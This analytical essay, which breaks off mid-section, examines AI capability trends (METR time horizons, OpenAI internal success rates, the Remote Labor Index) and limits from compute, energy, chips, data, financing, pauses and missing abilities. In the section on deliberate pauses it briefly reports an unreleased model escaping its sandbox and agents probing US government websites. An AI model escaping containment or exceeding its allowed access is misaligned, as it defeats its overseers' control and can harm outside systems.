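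A flat stretch like this can create an apparent break. Suppose an AI's ability rises steadily, at a rate that doubles its horizon every six months where difficulty rises normally, but difficulty rises only a tenth as fast between 2 and 30 minutes. That range is nearly four doublings, so the AI would normally take almost two years to cross it, but here it would take a little over two months. The chart would show a level jump of about 21 months even though the AI's ability kept rising at the same rate. METR's fitted curves smooth out some of this effect because they use tasks of all lengths together.

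The flat stretch cannot distort current comparisons much, because the leading models passed 30 minutes in early 2025. But there could be another at longer task lengths, for example between a week and a month, and METR would need many tasks of those lengths to find it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the conversion curve alongside the horizons, especially as collections grow to include longer tasks. They don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

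### Why the slope is safer than the level

The human time for each task is also uncertain. METR typically has about four human attempts at a task, and for 29% of tasks it had too few usable times and relied on a time set by an expert. Its standard analysis treats all these times as exact.

ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis in November 2026 with the uncertainty included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person who gives up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished it. A ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours. The doubling time hardly changed.

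The slope holds up because of how logarithms work. If every human time is wrong by the same factor k, every horizon h is wrong by that factor too, and:

log(k × h) = log(k) + log(h)

If every recorded task time is off by the same factor k, the trend line on a log scale moves up or down by log(k) and its slope stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can alter the slope, as would happen if METR had given its hardest tasks to its fastest professionals. If those professionals were twice as fast as usual on 16-hour tasks, no faster on one-minute tasks, and somewhere in between on the rest, the recorded times would span only 8.9 doublings instead of the 9.9 between one minute and 16 hours. A measured doubling time of 4 months would then correspond to a true one of about 3.6 months.

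### Success rates inside OpenAI

Both reanalyses use METR's tasks, so neither can show whether the trend holds for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the company's researchers and the tasks they delegate to AI agents. The first two rows of the table give the share of tasks that agents finished without human help, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other two rows give rough time horizons, calculated from those shares with METR's formula on the assumption that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

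| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, but fairly close for such a different source. The 80% horizon hardly grew, though it lies far below the shortest tasks in the data and is much less reliable.

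OpenAI cautions that researchers changed what they delegated during this period. Success varies greatly by type of task, so a change in the mix can raise the average even if agents don't improve. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). If checks made up a fifth of the work and this kind of coding the rest, agents would succeed 36% of the time. Raising the share of checks to two fifths would increase success to 47% with no improvement in the agents.

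The mix did move in roughly this direction. The Rundown AI, covering an earlier OpenAI report, noted that agents were doing more monitoring and troubleshooting of research runs. The opposite effect could also occur. Researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder work, and success would then rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI's figures can't separate these effects. To do that, OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same sample of real tasks.

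The definition of success matters just as much. In the earlier report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. If OpenAI had switched from counting every success to counting only unassisted ones, the measured success rate on those tasks would have fallen by more than half without the agents getting any worse. The earlier charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

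### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses company data of this kind to argue that the best-known trends badly overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, Naam finds that the time horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times as long. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

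At a four-month doubling time, a fixed gap of 33 to 41 times would push a forecast date back by about 20 months. A growing gap would be more serious, because the trend's slope would be wrong for real work.

Naam's benchmark horizons are inferred from models' ECI scores rather than measured by METR, and Naam notes the objection that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. The time horizon doubles with about every 5 ECI points, so the scores would have to be about 25 points too high to explain a 33-fold gap. That is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so an error in the ECI seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

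A comparison without the ECI gives a smaller gap. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week on METR's new tasks is measured at 50% success, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October data imply. The figure is rough, partly because OpenAI's researchers may have used several models that month.

Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies. Such a lead could inflate a comparison between the best model from any developer and OpenAI's internal results. In one such comparison by Naam, the leading model on September 1 has an inferred 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they match each company's data to the models it was using.

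The objection that some delegated tasks are impossible is stronger. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, while a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to do something impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 1, this cuts its measured 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 19% are impossible, the measured horizon falls to a twentieth. If 20% are impossible, an agent must succeed at all the others to reach 80%. The 50% horizon is much less affected and would shrink by 38% if 19% of tasks were impossible.

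METR's 80% horizon has problems too. METR (2026) explained in January that its formula has only two adjustable numbers for each model, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. When a model starts solving more long tasks, the whole fitted curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. The same effect may explain why the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data appears to have stalled. A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

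These objections cast more doubt on whether the gap is growing than on whether it exists. An 18-fold difference at 50% success is still large. Part of it probably arises because METR times newcomers to a project, who can take many times as long as insiders. If OpenAI bases its task lengths on researchers who know the project well, its two-hour tasks might take a newcomer more than a day.

### Paid work and office work

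The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is barely improving at real work. It tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

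Even here, the choice of scale affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. In Anthropic's results, two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. In percentage points, the rise from 2.5% to 21% is slightly smaller than the rise from 21% to 41.3%. In odds (successes per failure), the first rise is about tenfold and the second less than threefold. A forecaster could therefore call the latest result a jump when using percentage points, or a slower gain when using odds.

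Forty-one percent is also far from enough to replace a freelancer, and standards differ between employers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Models' work can improve for years and still fall short of a standard like this, for the same reason that strict scoring can hide gradual gains.

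### What survives a change of instrument

Agreement between measures is good evidence only if their errors are unrelated. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though with very different time horizons. A critic writing on the news site Transformer replies that these other benchmarks share many of the same flaws, because many of the figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

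The claim that AI has improved rapidly holds up despite this criticism, because several kinds of test show it. These include METR's time horizons, the ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses a professional's finished work as its standard. A doubling time of roughly three to five months for recent software tasks also holds up fairly well, but the difference between 3.6 and 4.3 months is too small to rely on, since a new set of tasks can shift the estimate by that much.

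Claims about the level of AI capability are far weaker. "AI can do a week of work" might be true of METR's tasks while agents at OpenAI fail more than half of the tasks that take a few hours. To forecast when AI will do a particular job, a forecaster has to measure the gap between AI's performance on the benchmark and on that job, and check whether the gap is stable.

A claimed break should appear both when old and new models take the same tasks and on a second measure that defines difficulty differently. The 2024 speed-up meets both conditions for coding and mathematics. There is no comparably strong test for the months in 2026 when METR's old tasks were saturated, so a modest break could have gone unseen then. Even a long record can leave the future trend uncertain. The reanalysis that questioned METR's 80% horizons also fitted four different growth curves to its data, and they fit the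 past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

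## Which limits on computing power, energy, data, money or policy could slow progress?

Developers have been increasing their use of computing power too quickly for the trend to last. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten more years of fivefold annual growth would make the largest run nearly ten million times bigger. If compute growth slows before AI reaches human-level general cognition, a forecast that extends the old trend will probably predict that milestone too early.

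In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by 2030. One of these limits is latency, the time data needs to pass through the successive steps of a training computation, which extra chips can't shorten.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 times |
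| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 times |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 times |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would be the first limit, followed by chips. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that size during 2029, so developers are roughly on the schedule that Epoch AI considered feasible.

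### Electricity

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 6 gigawatts, according to the 2024 study. The United States generates about 477 gigawatts on average, but delivering several gigawatts to one site is hard. Only about 27 American power plants have a capacity above 2.5 gigawatts, other customers have already contracted for much of their output, and the latest very large plants took around five years to build. Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and thought more than 10 was unlikely.

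By mid-2026 the largest known data center had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would pass 5 gigawatts in 2028 and 10 gigawatts in 2029. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, faster than power, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

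A shortage of electricity would slow progress gradually, because existing data centers would keep running and a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have them in three to five years. Forecasters would also see a construction slowdown in satellite images and building permits well before it affected training, since the largest data centers take up to two years to go from empty land to operation.

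### Chips

Analysts often count AI chips in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The 2024 study projected that about 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for one training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Chipmakers had sold only about 20 million for all purposes by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

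The stock of computing capacity is growing fast, but more slowly than at the start of the boom. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Memory is among the scarcest parts of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that fast memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

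Demand for computing power seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce, for a model of fixed size, grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The demand estimate relies on only rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). A company that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Chip rental prices, which give early warning of such a shortage, had already risen about 30% by May.

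The leading developers have partly avoided this limit by taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of that total at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would have 80% in a little over three years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's.

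To keep quadrupling, they would then need world spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise it expects compute growth to slow, but without a sudden halt, because chips would still improve and companies could still do research with the compute they had.

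### Training data

Epoch AI has estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. The need for text grows more slowly than compute if model size and training text grow at the same rate, as researchers have recommended since 2022. A fourfold increase in compute then needs only twice as much text.

Developers who run out of fresh text can reuse text, add images and video, or train on material written by AI models. Models may learn less from each of these substitutes, so a shortage should slow progress rather than stop it. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, also produces its own training material, so data could run short sooner for other kinds of work.

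There was no sign of a shortage of training text in 2026. A shortage should affect pretraining loss first, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast that year. However, developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders might not notice a shortage until base models stopped improving as expected.

### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much slower compute growth would delay milestones in the time horizon. Their model has two equations:

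Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is the compute used to train a model. A measures how good the algorithms are, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling C. In the second equation, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on E, the compute used for experiments. The constant β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help.

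The first equation implies that the horizon's growth rate is γ times the combined growth rates of C and A, where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more compute. For the second, divide both sides by A:

(growth rate of A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

If E grows at a steady rate, this fraction settles at a constant value. If algorithms improved faster than that, A^β would outgrow E^λ and slow their improvement, and if they improved more slowly, E^λ would outgrow A^β and speed it up. Once the fraction is constant, β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, so algorithms improve at λ/β times the rate at which experimental compute grows.

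Assuming that developers divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the two results combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

Whitfill and colleagues then used the historical record to argue that γ is constant. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly steady rates, which under this equation requires a steady γ. Everything in front of the last term is then a constant, so halving compute growth would halve the growth of the time horizon. (All of these are exponential growth rates, so half of fourfold a year is twofold.)

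Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose developers kept the algorithms nearly the same within each family. On logarithmic axes, horizons rose with compute in nearly straight lines of similar slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon about 2.8 times. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because it rests on two families and the lines flattened slightly at the top.

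The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under this forecast, AI models can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until compute growth halves, and every 14 months afterward. A milestone one doubling away when the slowdown starts arrives seven months late, and one five doublings away arrives almost three years late. The 80% horizon has been at least two doublings behind the 50% horizon.

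### How well the model holds up

Two variations support the main result. If the flattening at the top of the lines is real, each further gain takes more compute, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. If researchers' labor and compute both help improve algorithms, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

But the model doesn't fit the 2024 break. The time horizon's doubling time roughly halved, which under the model would require compute to grow about sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold. Something other than the quantity of compute must have contributed, and that factor could either offset a slowdown or run out and make it worse.

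The seven-year delay also depends on the old seven-month doubling time. GPT-6 Astra reportedly had a horizon of about one working week in the autumn of 2026. With a four-month doubling time, the best models would reach a one-month horizon, or about 170 working hours, around mid-2027. If the 80% horizon were five times shorter, it would reach one month in the spring of 2028. Both dates fall before or near the start of the projected slowdown, so the slowdown would delay these milestones only slightly, though it could still delay harder ones by years.

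The forecast also follows only OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If OpenAI slowed as planned and Anthropic didn't, the record would pass to Anthropic.

Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips, and is accurate only until such a process starts. Only experimental compute drives research in their main equation, so a million automated researchers would make no difference. Another version includes labor, giving it about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and assuming that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In this version, if AI agents raised the growth of research labor to fourfold a year, the extra labor would make up for nearly two-thirds of the loss from halving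 compute growth. The seven-year figure is therefore best read as an estimate for a world in which AI does little to speed up AI research.

### Gains that developers can make only once

Reinforcement learning is a likely source of the extra progress since 2024. When the first reasoning models appeared, developers used only a small part of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part enormously while adding little to the total. Multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total five and a half times as large if it starts at 50%.

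The table shows an invented developer whose total training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Year | Total compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 40-fold |
| 2 | 1,600 | 50% | 800 | 20-fold |
| 3 | 6,400 | 60% | 3,840 | 4.8-fold |
| 4 | 25,600 | 60% | 15,360 | 4-fold |

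In the first two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows far faster than total compute. Once reinforcement learning's share of the total stops rising, the two grow at the same rate. Any progress that depended on the difference then ends, though the developer keeps its earlier gains. If the time horizon doubled every three and a half months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven, it would remain about ten times as long as on the old trend, which is two years ahead.

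Early in 2026, some forecasters expected such a return to seven-month doublings by the end of that year or during 2027. It had not happened by November, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Perhaps the share was still rising or a new one-off gain had taken over, plausibly OpenAI's recovery in training larger base models. A series of one-off gains can look like a steady fast trend as long as a new one arrives when the last runs out.

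Developers can also raise scores by letting a model use more compute on each answer, but only until the price is so high that a customer would rather hire a person. This limit loosens over time because the cost of a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a hypothetical example in which replicating the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If costs fell five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same job would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

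The end of a one-off gain would slow progress within a year or so. Someone who knew a developer's spending on reinforcement learning could predict the slowdown fairly well, but outsiders rarely have those figures.

### Money

The companies that build most AI data centers used to pay for them with cash from their operations. Epoch AI found that, through early 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. Extending both trends, it projected that combined spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It projected that the same would happen in early 2027 for Alphabet, around the third quarter of 2027 for Meta and in 2028 for Microsoft.

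Capital spending overtook cash from operations sooner at Alphabet and Meta, and both had negative free cash flow by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The $3 trillion in the title is Bloomberg's count of the five companies' future commitments, which include leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Forecasts of 2026 spending also rose, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*.

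A company with negative free cash flow can keep building, but it depends on investors to do so. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon sold bonds. All five companies were still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life.

Sources disagree about how much more investors will lend. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and reports that data centers might need nearly $7 trillion in total investment by 2030. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its main evidence is nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data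 centers that Anthropic will use, under a program Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

Those loans relied largely on guarantees from suppliers whose own sales depend on the AI boom, so a loss of confidence in AI could weaken the borrower and its guarantors together. Of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips, $30 billion came with a promise from Broadcom, which supplies the chips, to cover most losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the remaining $4.5 billion, which had no such promise and lower priority for repayment, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gave the data center loans support similar to Broadcom's.

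New lending could therefore stop within weeks, and interest rates and quarterly accounts might give only a few months' warning. The effect on compute would be much slower. The chip lenders planned to release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so equipment that was already financed could keep arriving after new lending stopped.

AI compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute had been growing 2.6-fold a year, spending then stayed flat, and each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year. If no chips wore out, the stock would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. If time-horizon growth stayed proportional to compute growth, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about six and a half months in the first year, eight in the second and ten in the third.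 The trend's slope would fall severely over those three years, but the trend would not plateau.

### What falling prices can offset

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

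If funding became scarce, this fall in prices would keep existing AI capabilities affordable. A company with a fixed budget could buy about 13 times as much work of the same quality a year later. Cheaper models also let developers run more reinforcement learning and experiments for the same money, which should make a slowdown in frontier progress less severe.

The 13-fold figure measures how quickly it gets cheaper to match an old score, while a capability trend tracks new record scores. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study of benchmark prices, found that the price of a given score fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, while the top scores required increasingly expensive models. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a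 premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the fall may come from shrinking profit margins instead of better technology. One reader added that investors are subsidizing prices by covering AI companies' losses. If investors withdrew, prices might fall more slowly just when developers most needed them to fall.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the second pause covered its most capable models and lasted from September 20 to October 1.

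If the time horizon doubles every four months, 11 days of progress adds about 6% to it, far too little to show up in METR's estimates. Other companies also kept training. A pause by one developer affects the industry's record only if that developer is leading and stays idle long enough for its rivals' next models to fall short of the level it would have reached.

Delayed releases can affect a chart of AI capabilities more than the pause itself. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. These charts usually plot a model at its announcement date, so progress inside a company that withholds its models looks like a plateau, followed by a jump in level when it releases one.

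A long pause by every leading developer would be a real plateau. At the current pace, a year without progress would miss three doublings, leaving the time horizon at one-eighth of its trend value. Developers might recover some of that loss soon after the pause, because chips would continue to accumulate during it. If the stock of compute grew 2.6-fold during the year, a γ of 0.45 implies that the first models afterward would have horizons about one and a half times as long as those before the pause, even with no better algorithms.

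Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September, though rivals might be hard to persuade. Government pressure was weaker. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

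A pause is the most abrupt of these interruptions, since a company can stop a training run in minutes. OpenAI announced its September pause hours after disclosing the incidents. Forecasters can watch for public warnings and safety incidents, but these are weak guides to when a pause will start or how long it will last. The safeguards that follow might matter more. If every new model needed two extra months of checks, the trend would have a one-time delay of two months, but if checks took longer with each generation, its slope would fall.

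### A sudden loss of chips

War, a blockade or a new export rule could cut off chips much faster than a shortage of factories would. The risk is concentrated because one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain.

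The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China, where Huawei's data center in Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, according to Epoch AI. Trade data suggest that smugglers nevertheless moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese developers have remained only some months behind the best American models despite the limits, which suggests that a developer with fewer chips can still make progress, at least while there are leaders to learn from.

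A worldwide cutoff of chip sales would leave no unaffected developers to follow. Chips take roughly three to six months to go from sale to operation, so the stock of compute would stop growing that long after the cutoff. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms would still improve with a fixed stock of compute, but more slowly each year as ideas became harder to find. The time horizon would therefore flatten over several years, even if the cutoff came without warning.

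## Could missing abilities hold AI short of human-level general cognition?

Even with unlimited chips and money, AI might stop short of human-level general cognition because it lacks one ability that most jobs need. Several well-known researchers and writers expect this, though they disagree about which ability is missing. A capability trend could keep rising anyway, so a forecast based on it could fail without any break in the trend.

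### The weakest component

Someone running a project has to do the technical work, decide what is worth doing, and learn from what goes wrong. Technical excellence rarely makes up for an inability to learn. If general cognition needs many abilities together, the slowest one to develop limits how soon AI can reach human level.

The table shows a hypothetical AI's chances on a task with three parts, each needing a different ability. Each percentage is the chance that the AI does one part well. The task succeeds only if all three parts go well, so if the parts are independent, the chance of success is the product of the three percentages.

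| Year | Technical work | Judgment | Learning on the job | Average | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 32% | 1% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 2% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 5% | 53% | 3% |
| 3 | 99% | 70% | 5% | 58% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 70% | 60% | 76% | 42% |

Without the missing ability, success on the whole task can't exceed 5%, however good the other two abilities become. But the average nearly doubles from year 0 to year 3, so a forecaster who plotted it would think the AI was progressing well. In year 4, developers find a way for the AI to learn on the job. The average rises by 18 points, not much more than in year 1, while success on the whole task rises twelvefold. A missing ability can therefore cause a long stall and then a jump, much as airplanes broke the record for Atlantic crossings once they had enough range.

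One ability can sometimes stand in for another, though the example assumes it can't. An AI with a 5% chance of succeeding at a task has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. Repeated attempts work well for a computer program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but badly for a business plan, because someone still has to recognize which of the 60 plans is the good one.

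A weak ability may also just be developing later than others. METR found in 2025 that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both double every four months, the weaker skill is about two years behind. It becomes a lasting obstacle only if it improves much more slowly than other abilities.

So far, no weakness in AI's abilities seems to have stopped it from speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's researchers can still supply whatever their AI lacks, and weaknesses that people can make up for won't show up as bottlenecks until a company tries to remove those people.

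### Which abilities might be missing?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the main ability AI lacks is continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. In June 2025, he argued that people are useful largely because they build up context and correct their own mistakes, whereas a language model begins each session much as it began the last. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a white-collar worker does. That December, he guessed that this might take another 5 to 10 years.

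Patel used to ask why models that had memorized so much human knowledge had never combined it into a discovery. OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 refute that older argument, at least for mathematics. Capability trends are much weaker evidence about continual learning. METR's tasks require only the knowledge a newcomer would have, so an AI could do very well on them without being able to learn what an insider knows.

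Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that AI needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that it can use to predict the results of its actions. He thinks text contains too little knowledge of how things behave. In early 2022 he gave the example that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this and that a model trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations.

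LeCun also argued that small errors must accumulate until any long answer goes wrong, just as a 50-step task fails if any step fails. But error rates fell and models became better at correcting themselves, so the software tasks they could manage grew from minutes to about a working week in length. LeCun's doubts about physical skill have held up better, since it's much easier for AI to answer questions about physical objects than to handle them.

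François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, emphasize reliable abstraction, the ability to find a general rule and apply it correctly to unfamiliar cases. Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Scores on the original puzzles rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and Chollet argued that making language models larger would not solve them. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more compute.

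Chollet accepted this as a real advance, but pointed out that o3 still failed some puzzles that people find easy. In his view, AI will be general when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a weakest-component test, because AI fails it if there is even one kind of easy task it can't do. Chollet's group released harder puzzles in March 2025. Reasoning models at first scored only a few percent on them, but the best scores passed 50% by the end of the year.

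Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was hitting a wall. The best models then had time horizons of under four minutes on METR's tasks, so deep learning was not close to a wall in software. His complaint that neural networks are unreliable and should be combined with explicit rules has more support. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents still did far worse at complex inference coding than at checking training runs.

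Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, doubts that language models use the right kind of learning algorithm. In June 2025 he argued that the human brain relies on a fairly simple, general method of learning that nobody has yet worked out. He expects language models to level off before they match it. He also expects that whoever discovers the method could go from unimpressive results to superhuman AI with little further research and surprisingly little hardware. His view predicts a plateau in today's trend, followed by an enormous level jump. Recent progress hardly tests this view, because Byrnes names no score at which language models should stall.

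The failed predictions were all based on the inference that if the models of the day couldn't do a task, later models wouldn't be able to either. That inference now has a poor record, which is a reason to doubt the next prediction of this kind. A lasting limit could still exist, since no AI can yet do every kind of mental work.

### Judgment without fast feedback

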